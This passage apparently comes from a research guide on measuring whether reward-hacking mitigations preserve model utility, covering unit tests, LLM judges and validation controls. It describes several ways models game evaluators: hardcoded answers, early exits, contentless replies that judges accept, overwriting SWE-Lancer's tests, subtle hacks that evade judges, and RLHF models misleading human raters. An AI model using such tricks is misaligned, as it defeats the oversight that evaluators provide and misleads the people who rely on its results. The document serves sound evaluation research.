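Isolated grading is the simplest fix. The researcher copies the finished program into a clean environment with the original tests and keeps the model's code out of the process that records the score. Hu and colleagues' strict evaluator runs the program in a separate process, calls the required function and compares the output as text. An early exit produces no answer and counts as a failure, an object that equals everything no longer helps, and the evaluator never loads the configuration file. But it uses the same test inputs as the leaky evaluator, so it still accepts hardcoded answers. Hu and colleagues report that the strict pass rates of their Qwen models mainly reflected hardcoding. The researcher therefore needs fresh test inputs as well as isolation.

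Generating more tests is now fairly cheap. UTBoost cost about $1.60 per task in model fees, and SWE-ABS cost about $5 for each task whose tests it improved. In SWE-ABS, tests written to reach new lines of code only raised the number of tasks with improved tests from 190 to 198. Tests written to catch incorrect mutants raised it to 251, so it helps to look for specific mistakes that the existing tests would miss.

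The main objection to stricter tests is that they also reject more correct code. SWE-ABS inspected all 500 tasks, found that 53 (10.6%) had new tests tied to details of the reference patch, and corrected these by hand. Dropping those tasks instead would have reduced the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 (about 15% of the total).

To measure this problem directly, Lu and colleagues asked coding agents to write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on about 28,000 correct and 55,000 incorrect patches, as labelled by the official tests. The last two columns below apply the error model's shrinking factor, a − f, to their results, treating every incorrect patch that the agents' tests did not reject as a false pass.

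| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | a − f | Measured size of a true 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 0.39 | 3.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 0.51 | 5.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 0.53 | 5.3 points |

The test suites that rejected the most wrong patches were the worst of the three at showing a loss of ability, because they also rejected half of the correct patches. The agents that wrote the tests had to work from the issue alone, on tasks that Lu and colleagues had selected partly for difficulty. UTBoost and SWE-ABS have access to the reference patch, so their tests should be more accurate.

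Checking that the tests fail on the old code and pass on a reference patch catches gross errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests passed this check on 59.3% of tasks, but they also classified every other patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks. In one task for Caddy, a web server, the model's test passed the check but ignored the order of network addresses, which the official tests cover. It also required an error message for an empty setting, which neither the issue nor the official tests require. A better check uses several correct solutions that work in different ways. After loosening a test, for instance, Aggarwal and Hu confirmed that patches that had solved the original task still passed.

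Human review can estimate how much error remains. Reviewers should see a random sample of both passes and failures from each arm, without knowing which arm produced them. If M is an arm's pass rate, p the share of its passes that reviewers find correct and q the share of its failures that they find correct, the estimated true success rate is

s = M·p + (1 − M)·q.

With a pass rate of 60%, p = 0.8 and q = 0.05, this gives 50%. The reviewers need to judge whether the code works and record complaints about style separately, or the estimate will mix the two as METR's merge rate does. The sample also has to be fairly large. If reviewers find 10 wrong programs among 50 passes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of passes that are false runs from about 11% to 33%, which is too wide to detect a modest difference between arms.

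## Using LLM judges to measure utility

Researchers often use an LLM judge to evaluate qualities that a test suite cannot check, such as whether a summary is faithful or advice is useful. The judge is a second language model prompted to score or compare responses. Unlike word-overlap scores, it can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording. But its judgement can depend on a response's style as well as its correctness, and mitigations often change a model's style.

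### What judges measure in mitigation studies

#### Win rates

To calculate a win rate, the researcher shows the judge two models' responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the mitigated model's response, usually with ties counting as half. If the two models are equally good, the win rate should be near 50%.

As Fiedler points out, the error model for single responses also applies to win rates. Here s is the share of pairs in which people would prefer the mitigated response, a is the share of those pairs in which the judge agrees, and f is the share of the remaining pairs in which the judge wrongly picks the mitigated response. Suppose a judge agrees with people 80% of the time, whichever response they prefer, so that a = 0.8 and f = 0.2. If people prefer the mitigated model in only 40% of pairs, the measured win rate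 is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 44%. Random error pulls a win rate towards 50%, the result a researcher wants when trying to show that a mitigation preserved capability.

A researcher can also compare each arm with a fixed third model, but the usefulness of the comparison depends on that model's strength. If both arms beat a weak baseline 95% of the time, a real difference between them is hard to detect because both win rates are near the maximum.

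#### Quality scores

A helpfulness or quality score rates each response by itself, for example from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. The score's meaning depends on the judge's prompt, and its name can be misleading. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o score "solution quality" on 100 prompts from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of tasks whose prompts describe the flawed metric used to grade the answer. However, the template in their appendix instructs the judge to rate how insecure the code is from 0 to 100, rather than the quality of the solution, and says that incorrect code is fine.

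The same text appears in the paper's template for judging insecure code, so this may be a copying mistake in the appendix, and the experiments may have used a different prompt. The paper's claim about preserved capability is based on two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU, not on this score. Tan and colleagues used the solution-quality score to check whether their models still had the narrow hacking habit from training, but a reader who saw only the label could easily mistake it for a utility metric.

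A rubric makes the judge's task more explicit by listing criteria, and the score is the share of them that the response satisfies. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that rubrics written by language models often have gaps. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. It gets full marks because the rubric covers only the name of the capital. The proposed remedy is to have a language model write bad responses that satisfy the rubric, then revise the rubric to catch them. Across nine sets of paired responses with known preferences, this raised the share of pairs that the rubrics ranked correctly from 70.1% to 77.1%.

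#### Checks for degenerate output

Some studies use a judge only to check for degenerate output, meaning text that is empty, cut off or stuck in a loop. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek and colleagues did this when they tested steering on 309 natural-language tasks from School of Reward Hacks. In a single call, a judge model named GLM-5 decided whether each response was a hack, rated its quality from 1 to 5 and flagged degenerate output. The results tables leave out the quality ratings, so the capability evidence on these tasks comes from the other two labels:

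| Version of the model | Hack | Degenerate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42% | 4% | 54% |
| Optimised steering vector, highest strength | 6% | 11% | 83% |
| Vector from the average difference between hacking and declining | 28% | 1% | 72% |

The optimised vector reduced hacking by 36 points but raised degenerate output by 7 points. The judge's instructions don't count an empty or unfinished answer as a hack unless the visible part already contains one, so making the model produce such answers lowers the hack rate. Without a separate column for degenerate output, this damage would have looked like part of the reduction in hacking.

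The last column, which the paper calls "honest and complete", includes every finished answer that isn't a hack, however poor, so a model that gave a dull, wrong answer to every prompt would score 100%. The check can detect a broken model, but it can't establish that a working model is as capable as before.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle incoherent responses. When Tan and colleagues measured how often their models gave misaligned answers, they first removed answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for coherence. That was reasonable because gibberish isn't evidence of bad intentions, but the same filtering would hide a mitigation's damage to utility. If a mitigation makes 20 of 100 responses incoherent and leaves the others unchanged, the average over the remaining 80 shows no loss.

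### The case for judges

Judges often agree closely with people on ordinary responses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked several judges whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, then compared 500 of the verdicts with their own judgments. GPT-4o's agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On VerifyBench, a public benchmark with human-checked labels, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time, while a rule-based maths checker was right 67% of the time. The rule-based checker was presumably at a disadvantage because some VerifyBench answers are words instead of numbers, but utility evaluations often include such answers too.

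A judge can be useful even if it is worse at the task than the model it is judging, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to judge a model's solutions to integration problems. GPT-4o scored only 42% on a 20-problem university exam, but training on its verdicts raised the judged model's score on that exam from 50% to 67%.

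Stronger judges can also be harder to exploit. When Simonds and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on Countdown puzzles with a fixed copy of the same model as the judge, the model learned to fool the judge under all but the most explicit of four judging prompts. GPT-4o was much less sensitive to the wording of its prompt and resisted exploitation better, but the comparison is loose because GPT-4o judged integration problems, not Countdown.

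### How verdicts go wrong

#### Length, formatting and position

An LLM judge may favour longer answers and those with headings and bullet points. A mitigation that stops a model from padding its answers can then lower its win rate even if the answers lose nothing useful, and a mitigation that makes the model write longer explanations can raise it.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge may also favour a response because of its position. Suppose two arms are equally good and the judge picks the first response 60% of the time. If the mitigated response always comes first, its win rate is 60%. Judging every pair in both orders brings the average back to 50%. The share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order is also worth reporting, since a judge that often changes its verdict has little ability to detect a real difference.

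#### Confident explanations

An LLM judge that reads a persuasive argument for a wrong answer may accept the answer. Simonds and colleagues avoided this by showing the judge only the text inside designated answer tags. This works for integrals and arithmetic expressions, which can be judged on their own, but not for medical advice or essays, where the judge also has to assess the explanation.

#### Replies with no content

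Zhao and colleagues found a cruder failure when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only a generic introduction of fewer than 30 tokens, which the judge kept marking as correct. They then tested judges on five sets of reasoning questions, using ten replies that contained no answer, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Every judge had the correct answer for comparison. The paper's summary reports false-positive rates as high as 80%, and the detailed results show rates above 90% for some judges and questions.

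| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty replies accepted, average | Empty replies accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty replies. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers therefore gives little information about how it will treat strange ones. Model size doesn't reliably predict this either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters agreed well with people and had relatively few false positives, while the 32- and 72-billion versions accepted more empty replies.

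The researchers' own fix was to train a judge, Master-RM-7B, on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 contentless openings labelled as wrong. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped on mathematics, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote was less dependable, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

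These judges are old by now, and some newer ones do better, but the result matters for any mitigation that sometimes breaks the model. GPT-4o accepted a blank reply to 35.9% of the grade-school problems, so a researcher who passed blank outputs to a judge like this would record some of them as correct. A simple program can remove blank outputs and score them as failures before the judging starts.

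### Which judge errors a model learns to exploit

A flaw in a judge affects a comparison only if at least one of the models produces responses that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which flaws a model finds when a judge supplies its training reward. They argue that training can reinforce a pattern only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They define a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the model produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and that the judge accepts 75% of the time earns about 1.9 rewards per step.

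The researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems in 36 main runs with seven judges. The model almost never produced the 14 studied patterns by itself, so they planted examples at different rates in its fine-tuning data. The model exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. In runs without planted patterns, the model exploited none within 300 steps, so the results are more useful for predicting which flaw a model will exploit than whether it will exploit one in an ordinary run.

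Exploitation also happened only on hard problems. In GRPO, an accepted exploit on a hard problem is often the only rewarded response in its group, so it gets about 2.6 times the weight it would get on an easy problem.

Judges that were highly accurate on ordinary answers were still exploited. The six that Lyu and colleagues measured had balanced accuracies between 93% and 99% on the model's own answers. One judge was fine-tuned from another. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (97.9% versus 93.3%), but on hard problems the trained model exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original judge in only one. The newest judge in the study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially one of the 14 patterns.

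The same reasoning explains why a judge's false-pass share can differ between two arms even though the judge itself never changes. If w_k is the share of an arm's wrong answers that are of type k, and f_k is the judge's acceptance rate for that type, then

f = Σ w_k · f_k.

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers and 60% of wrong answers in a certain confident style. If 20% of the unmitigated arm's wrong answers are in that style, its f is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. If the mitigation eliminates the style, the mitigated arm's f is 0.10, so the judge accepts the unmitigated arm's wrong answers twice as often as the mitigated arm's.

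### When one judge supplies both numbers

A study's claims about hacking and utility are not independent if the same judge, or a closely related model, measures both. Suppose that in each arm, 30 of every 100 responses are hacks and 50 are honest and good. The unmitigated model's hacks are all blatant, and the judge catches them. The mitigated model hacks just as often, but 20 of its 30 hacks are subtle, and the judge mistakes them for good work. The measured hack rate drops from 30% to 10%, and the share of responses rated good rises from 50% to 70%. Both apparent improvements come from the judge's failure to detect the same 20 hacks.

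The problem is worse if the judge also supplied the penalty during training, because the mitigated model may have learned to evade it, as models did in Wong and colleagues' experiments. A judge that supplied the original reward, as in their medical environment, is more likely to favour the unmitigated model.

Meek and colleagues' study has a mild form of the problem. GLM-5 labelled the sentences used to build the steering vectors, and it made a fair number of mistakes: its labels for hacking had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels. GLM-5 also judged which of the steered model's answers to School of Reward Hacks were hacks. If GLM-5 tends to miss a certain kind of hack, the vectors may fail to suppress it and the evaluation may fail to count it. The sentences came from coding transcripts and the test tasks were in natural language, so GLM-5's mistakes on the two probably overlap less.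 The study's solve rates on programming problems come from running tests, so they don't have this weakness.

Asking for a hack label and a quality rating in one call also links the two measurements, because a judge that has just labelled a response as a hack may rate its quality lower for that reason alone. Separate calls with separate prompts avoid this, and using a different judge for each measurement is better still. Even a model that detects hacks well, as GPT-5 did on Gabor and colleagues' contest programs, shouldn't also supply the quality score if the study has an alternative.

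### Reducing bias in the verdicts

#### Controlling for length

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the mitigated model if both responses were equally long. Stiennon and colleagues' adjustment of human preferences works for judges too. If P is the probability that the judge picks the mitigated response, and n_mit and n_unmit are the lengths of the two responses, the researcher fits

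log(P / (1 − P)) = δ + γ · log(n_mit / n_unmit).

When the answers are equally long, the last term is zero, so the adjusted win rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)). Suppose the mitigated answers are half as long, the raw win rate is 44% and γ is 0.6. Then δ is about 0.17 and the adjusted win rate is 54%, so adjusting for length turns an apparent loss into a gain.

As with overlap scores, the unadjusted number belongs in the paper too, because a shorter answer may leave out something useful, such as a warning about side effects.

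*ODIN* (2024) proposes a reward model that separates quality from length, and uses GPT-4 to evaluate the policies trained with it. To account for length in this evaluation, the researchers plotted GPT-4's scores against average response length for each training method and traced the best score at each length. Their method's curve was above the baselines' curves except possibly among the shortest responses. For human evaluation, they chose models of similar average length from each curve.

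The plot makes fewer assumptions than a regression and shows whether the two arms' lengths overlap. However, it needs several versions of each model. *ODIN*, for example, evaluated three checkpoints from each run, including the one with the highest reward. Every arm should contribute the same number of versions, because taking the best score at each length favours the method with more versions.

#### Choosing and blinding the judge

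A judge may favour text from its own model family, but this matters less in a mitigation study than in a comparison of different companies' models. Both arms of a mitigation study usually start from the same base model, so any bias should largely cancel. A judge from another family is useful mainly because it is less likely to share the blind spots of the model that supplied the reward, the penalty or the hack labels.

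A judge from a different model family can still be inaccurate, though. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large, which is unrelated to Gemma, could barely tell right from wrong in Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, with an a − f of 0.09. A second judge from Gemma's own family, Gemma 4 31B, did slightly better, with an a − f of 0.18.

Removing the model's name is not enough to blind a judge, because a mitigated model may announce that it won't game the tests or refer to rules in its system prompt, and the judge could reward those phrases. Researchers can remove system prompts and hidden reasoning from the judge's input. Phrases in the answer are harder to remove without changing its quality, but researchers can count how often they appear in each arm and compare verdicts on answers with and without them.

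### Correcting verdicts with human labels

If people label a random sample of each arm's responses, the researcher can estimate a and f directly. Solving the error model for the true success rate then gives

s = (M − f) / (a − f).

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for judges. Here is an example in which the judge has the two false-pass shares calculated above:

| Arm | Judge's acceptance rate M | a | f | Corrected success rate s |
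|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.571 |
| Mitigated | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.600 |

The raw verdicts show a loss of 2 points, and the corrected ones a gain of 2.9.

The correction works only if each arm has its own labels. If the researcher pooled the labels and used f = 0.15 for both arms, the corrected rates would be 0.600 and 0.573. The mitigated arm would still trail, by 2.7 points instead of 2, so the correction would increase the error. Lee and colleagues show that a and f can carry over to a new set of responses if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. That condition may well not hold across the two arms of a mitigation study.

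In Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts when the true difference between two models was 5 points and the judge's a − f was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. Fiedler advises reporting a − f for each model and a confidence interval for the difference between them. The interval must include zero to justify sharing labels, but that isn't sufficient, because a small sample produces a wide interval even when a − f differs between the models.

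Human labels are expensive, and a small sample may leave the result undecided. With 200 labelled responses per arm and an unlimited number of judged ones, the 95% interval for the 2.9-point gain is roughly ±9 points. The formula from the section on unit tests, s = M·p + (1 − M)·q, which relies on the shares of accepted and rejected responses that people find correct, uses the same labels more efficiently. The table gives the approximate number of labels needed for the interval around the gain to exclude zero, treating the two arms as independent samples:

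| Method | Human labels per arm |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone, no judge | 2,300 |
| Correction using a and f | 1,800 |
| Correction using p and q | 1,000 |

In this example, a fairly good judge reduces the labelling needed by only about a fifth with the usual correction, and by a little over half with the better one. A more accurate judge would reduce it further. Using the same prompts in both arms should also reduce it, because some of the variation between prompts then cancels out.

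All of this assumes that the human labels are right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives reason to doubt it when the model has learned from human approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, made the study's models more convincing without necessarily making them more correct:

| Task and training reward | Human error rate before RLHF | Human error rate after RLHF |
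|---|---|---|
| Question answering, reward specific to the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. People accepted many more wrong answers after the training, sometimes with complete confidence. A model trained on the true reward instead misled people far less often when it was wrong. The flawed reward therefore seems responsible, which means human error rates, like a judge's, can differ between the arms of a mitigation study.

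Later work found a similar drift with automated judges. When Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on simple integration problems with a fixed copy of itself as the judge, the judge gradually accepted a larger share of wrong answers, although the model's real performance also improved. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest that this happens because training reinforces errors that the model already makes often enough and the judge already accepts.

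Human labellers therefore need a way to check responses, such as comparing factual claims with a source, running programs on new inputs or working from a reference solution, so that their verdicts depend less on how convincing a response is. It also helps to include some responses whose correctness the researcher can establish independently. If labellers make more mistakes on one arm's responses than on the other's, the human labels also need correcting.

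## Testing the utility metric before trusting it

Overlap scores, unit tests and LLM judges fail in different ways, but a researcher can check any of them with the same three controls:

- **Damaged model:** weaken the model on purpose and confirm that the score falls.
- **Empty policy:** score blank, copied or constant answers and confirm that they fail.
- **Optimised policy:** select or train responses purely to score well on the metric, and see whether an independent measure of quality rises too.

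It is best to test the utility metric before looking at the mitigated arm's score, because a researcher who already knows that score may be tempted to keep whichever metric makes the mitigation look best.

### A damaged model

An unchanged score is evidence of preserved capability only if a loss of capability would have changed it. Researchers can test this by scoring an earlier training checkpoint, a copy of the model with random noise added to its weights, or a smaller model from the same family.

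The damage should be about as large as the smallest loss that the study needs to detect, since almost any metric will score a badly damaged model lower than a working one. Replacing some of the intact model's responses with a weaker model's gives fine control over the size of the damage. Suppose careful human review shows that the intact model solves 80% of the problems and the weaker model solves 30%. Replacing a random tenth of the responses then lowers the true success rate by 5 points. If the metric falls by 3 points, a − f in the error model is about 0.6. If the metric doesn't measurably fall, it couldn't reveal a 5-point loss in the mitigated arm either.

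At least one damaged model should imitate the side effect that the researcher fears. Noise in the weights tends to produce garbled text, which even a crude metric penalises, but a mitigation is more likely to make a model give up early or skip awkward cases. If a steering vector might make an agent finish too soon, for example, the researcher could cap the number of steps the agent may take.

A benchmark often fails this control because it is saturated, meaning that the models already solve nearly all of it. For example, the intact and damaged models might both always solve 180 of a benchmark's 200 problems, while the success rate on the other 20 drops from 80% to 60%. The overall score would then fall only from 98% to 96%, a difference of four problems, which chance could easily hide in a single run. If all 200 problems were as hard as those 20, the score would fall by 20 points.

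Problems that no model can solve are just as uninformative. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. This lowered the measured score of the best open-source agent by 28 points. The paper also recommends running a known correct solution to every task, which would expose the broken ones.

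A metric can also be too coarse to detect a loss of capability, as with a check for degenerate output. A model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark such as MMLU may not change if the model gets worse at long programming tasks but recalls as many facts as before.

### An empty policy

An empty policy gives a worthless response whatever the task is, so it should score close to zero, or at chance level on multiple-choice questions. But copied text can be a passable answer, such as when the opening of a news article is used as a summary. In those cases, its score only has to be well below that of a good answer.

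The best evidence that this control is necessary comes from agentic benchmarks, which test whether a model can complete multi-step tasks with tools. Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for these benchmarks based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent has succeeded. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and reporting problems in all ten. Nine of the ten had not published the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, which is one of the checklist's reporting items.

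τ-bench, which simulates customer service, shows what this can miss. Some of its customers make impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, leaving the database as it was. But the grader checks only the final database and, for some tasks, whether the reply contains a required piece of text. An agent that does nothing therefore passes the impossible tasks.

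| Benchmark | What the trivial agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Nothing | 38% |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Outputs all the data | 40% |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | Nothing | 6% |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | Outputs all the data | 9.6% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Replaces the tests with one that always passes | 100% |

An agent running on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* gives a similar comparison for o4-mini-high, a later OpenAI model. The SWE-Lancer agent does slightly more work than the do-nothing agent. SWE-Lancer's tests are in a password-protected ZIP file, but anyone can list and overwrite the file's contents without the password.

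In a mitigation study, a flaw like the one in τ-bench rewards mitigations that make the agent give up more often, a common side effect. Suppose a mitigation makes the GPT-4o agent give up immediately on a random fifth of the airline tasks. Its expected score rises slightly, from 35% to 35.6% (0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 38%), even though the agent has become less useful.

Subtracting 38 points from every score wouldn't solve this, because an agent that tries to help can wrongly change the database and fail tasks that the empty policy passes. It would be better to require evidence of work, such as looking up the booking and telling the customer why the change is impossible. Reporting results for possible and impossible tasks separately would also help.

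Constant answers can expose a different flaw. KernelBench tests programs for graphics processors by running them on random numbers and comparing their output with a reference program's. One of its functions, relu(x − 2), returns x − 2 if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the right answer is always zero, so a program that always returns zero would pass. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write more varied tests, checked them by hand, and found that the original tests had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

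Language-model judges also need this control, since some accept replies with no content. In WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, the judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

### An optimised policy

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest way to put a metric under optimization pressure. It requires no training, and it exposed the weakness of ROUGE. The researcher selects the responses that score highest on the metric, then measures their quality another way. If the metric rises while the other measure stays flat or falls, the metric is rewarding something besides quality.

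As with pass@k, more attempts mean more false passes. If each wrong program independently has a 2% chance of passing a test suite, best-of-64 sampling finds a false pass on about 73% of the problems the model can't solve, so a weakness that was hard to notice becomes obvious.

Best-of-N sampling finds only exploits that the model already produces, which is its main limit. Training on the metric can make a rare exploit common enough for further training to build on, and instructing a model to cheat can produce exploits that would almost never appear by chance. The control should apply at least as much optimization pressure as the arms were under. If both arms trained for hundreds of steps on a reward that resembles the metric, choosing the best of four responses is too weak a test.

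In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned models to write summaries that a fixed GPT-4 judge would prefer, and compared the judge's scores with human ratings at ten checkpoints. The correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the last, and with a Llama judge it fell from 0.79 to 0.58. A researcher who had validated either judge only at the start would have overestimated its accuracy on the trained model.

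The independent measure must not share the metric's weaknesses. For code, it could be a strengthened test suite that was not used in the selection. For text, it could be a review by experts who check each claim against a source.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter and colleagues also propose a test for individual responses, which they call the Evaluator Stress Test. It estimates how much of a response's score depends on its form and how much on its content. For each response, the researcher creates five variants with a different form, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, while keeping the length within 5%. Another five variants keep the form but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. Let Δ_form be the original score minus the average score of the first five variants, and Δ_content the original score minus the average of the other five.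 Then

G = Δ_form / (Δ_form + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The test flags a response if G is above a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6 using human labels.

In one example, the judge scored two outputs 8.2 and 8.1 out of 10, but people scored them 5.1 and 7.9. The first output used bullet points and headings to present repetitive content, and its Δ_form was 0.31 and its Δ_content −0.12. The second, which people liked, had a Δ_form of 0.08 and a Δ_content of 0.15, so its G was about 0.35.

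#### The semantic audit

The comparison makes sense only if changing the form leaves the meaning alone. A semantic audit therefore accepts a variant only if its embedding similarity to the original is above 0.85 and a second model gives a score above 0.7 that each text follows from the other. Summaries must also keep more than 80% of the key entities, such as names. About 94% of the form variants and 92% of the content variants passed. People who checked 100 variants of each type agreed that the meaning was the same in 87% of cases. The false-alarm rate was 6.2% with the audit's standard thresholds, 14.8% with looser ones and 3.1% with stricter ones, but the stricter thresholds also cut recall from 78.6% to 71.3%.

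The content variants must also pass the audit, which limits what they can test. A paraphrase with the same meaning tests whether the judge is sensitive to wording, not whether it detects mistakes. A good judge's scores should barely change for either set of variants, which would make G a ratio of two small, noisy numbers. G can also fall outside its intended range of 0 to 1, as in the example with repetitive content, where it is about 1.6. It would be better to report the two differences separately and add a third set of variants containing real errors, such as a wrong number or a reversed conclusion, which should lower the score.

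#### What the error rates measure

The paper's best-known figures come from reinforcement learning in games and simulated control tasks. The detector flagged 81.7% of the hacks (recall), and 78.4% of the cases it flagged were hacks (precision). Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, or complete runs of a task, and found hacking in 21.3% of them.

However, these figures measure the performance of six other detectors combined, not the effect of changing form and content. The detectors look for signs such as unusual action sequences or a gap between the reward and the true objective. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had already published the same figures for the same number of episodes in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, using those six detectors and no form or content variants. Some of the detectors require the true objective, which a researcher who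 relies on a utility metric usually can't measure.

At these error rates, the detectors would catch about 375 of the roughly 459 hacks in the 2,156 episodes, miss 84 and flag 103 honest episodes, a false-alarm rate of about 6%. If a mitigation cut hacking to 5% and the detectors' recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about 41% of the flags would be correct. The share of flagged episodes would fall from 22% to 10%, so a true reduction of 16 points would look like one of 12. Discarding every flagged response before measuring utility would then remove more honest work than hacks from the mitigated arm, so the flags are better used to choose responses for human inspection.

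For language models, the researchers collected 1,200 human-labelled instances across summarisation, instruction following, safety and long-form question answering. The abstract gives a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, but these match only one of the 32 experimental conditions, in which a small Llama model learned to write summaries that GPT-4 scored highly. The overall figures, in the appendix, are 71.7% and 75.2%. Both sets of figures are for a combination of detectors that includes the stress test, a check on reasoning and a measure of how far the judge's scores drift from human ratings. Removing the stress test lowered overall precision to 68.1% and recall to 70.8%, a drop of about four points each.

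Used alone, the stress test caught 76.4% of exploits that depended on format. It caught only 18.3% of fabricated citations, 14.2% of confident falsehoods and 11.7% of sycophantic agreement, because these keep their appeal when the layout changes. The test is therefore a reasonable check on whether formatting confounds a judge's comparison of two arms, but a low G is little evidence that an answer is good.

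### A worked control table

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a coding study is considering two utility metrics. Metric A is the pass rate on 200 short, familiar exercises, and metric B is the pass rate on 500 recent problems, with held-out tests and isolated grading. Programmers who have reference solutions also review a large sample of the answers to the recent problems.

| Control | Model or answer | Metric A | Metric B | Judged correct by reviewers (recent problems) |
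|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Intact model | 97% | 52% | 50% |
| Damaged | A quarter of the training steps | 97% | 44% | 41% |
| Damaged | Noise in the weights | 96% | 39% | 35% |
| Damaged | Smaller model | 95% | 31% | 26% |
| Empty | Blank program | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Empty | Copy of the problem statement | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Empty | Program that always prints 0 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Optimised | Best of 16, selected by the metric | 99% | 66% | 62% |

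Metric A fails the damaged-model control because its problems are too easy. According to the reviewers, the model with a quarter of the training solves 9 points fewer of the recent problems than the intact model, but its score on metric A is the same. The smaller model solves about half as many recent problems as the intact one, but loses only 2 points on metric A. A mitigated arm could be as weak as the quarter-trained model and still score 97%, which a paper might present as fully preserved capability. Metric A grades answers accurately and passes the other controls. Empty answers fail. Suppose also that a separate review of the exercises found that selection raised the share of correct programs from 96% to 98%, in line with the metric.

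Metric B passes all three controls. It falls by 8, 13 and 21 points in the damaged models, where the reviewers find losses of 9, 15 and 24, so a − f is a little under 0.9. Selection raises the metric by 14 points and the reviewers' figure by 12, which suggests that it picks up some additional false passes. If the tests accept 96% of correct programs throughout, the false-pass share rises from 8% to 17%. This increase is tolerable if both arms have had similar training, but if only one has trained against tests like these, the researcher should have reviewers check a sample from each arm.

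The researcher should set the pass marks before anyone sees the table. Here, they might require that the metric fall at least half as much as any loss the reviewers find, that empty answers score no more than 2%, and that, when the metric is used for selection, the reviewers' figure rise at least two thirds as much as the metric.

### Unknown exploits and adaptive attacks

A metric can withstand every exploit the researcher tries in these controls and still have one that nobody has thought of. Something similar happened in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Many proposed defences stopped existing attacks, then failed when other researchers designed attacks specifically for them. Researchers in that field now expect a defence to be tested against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works.

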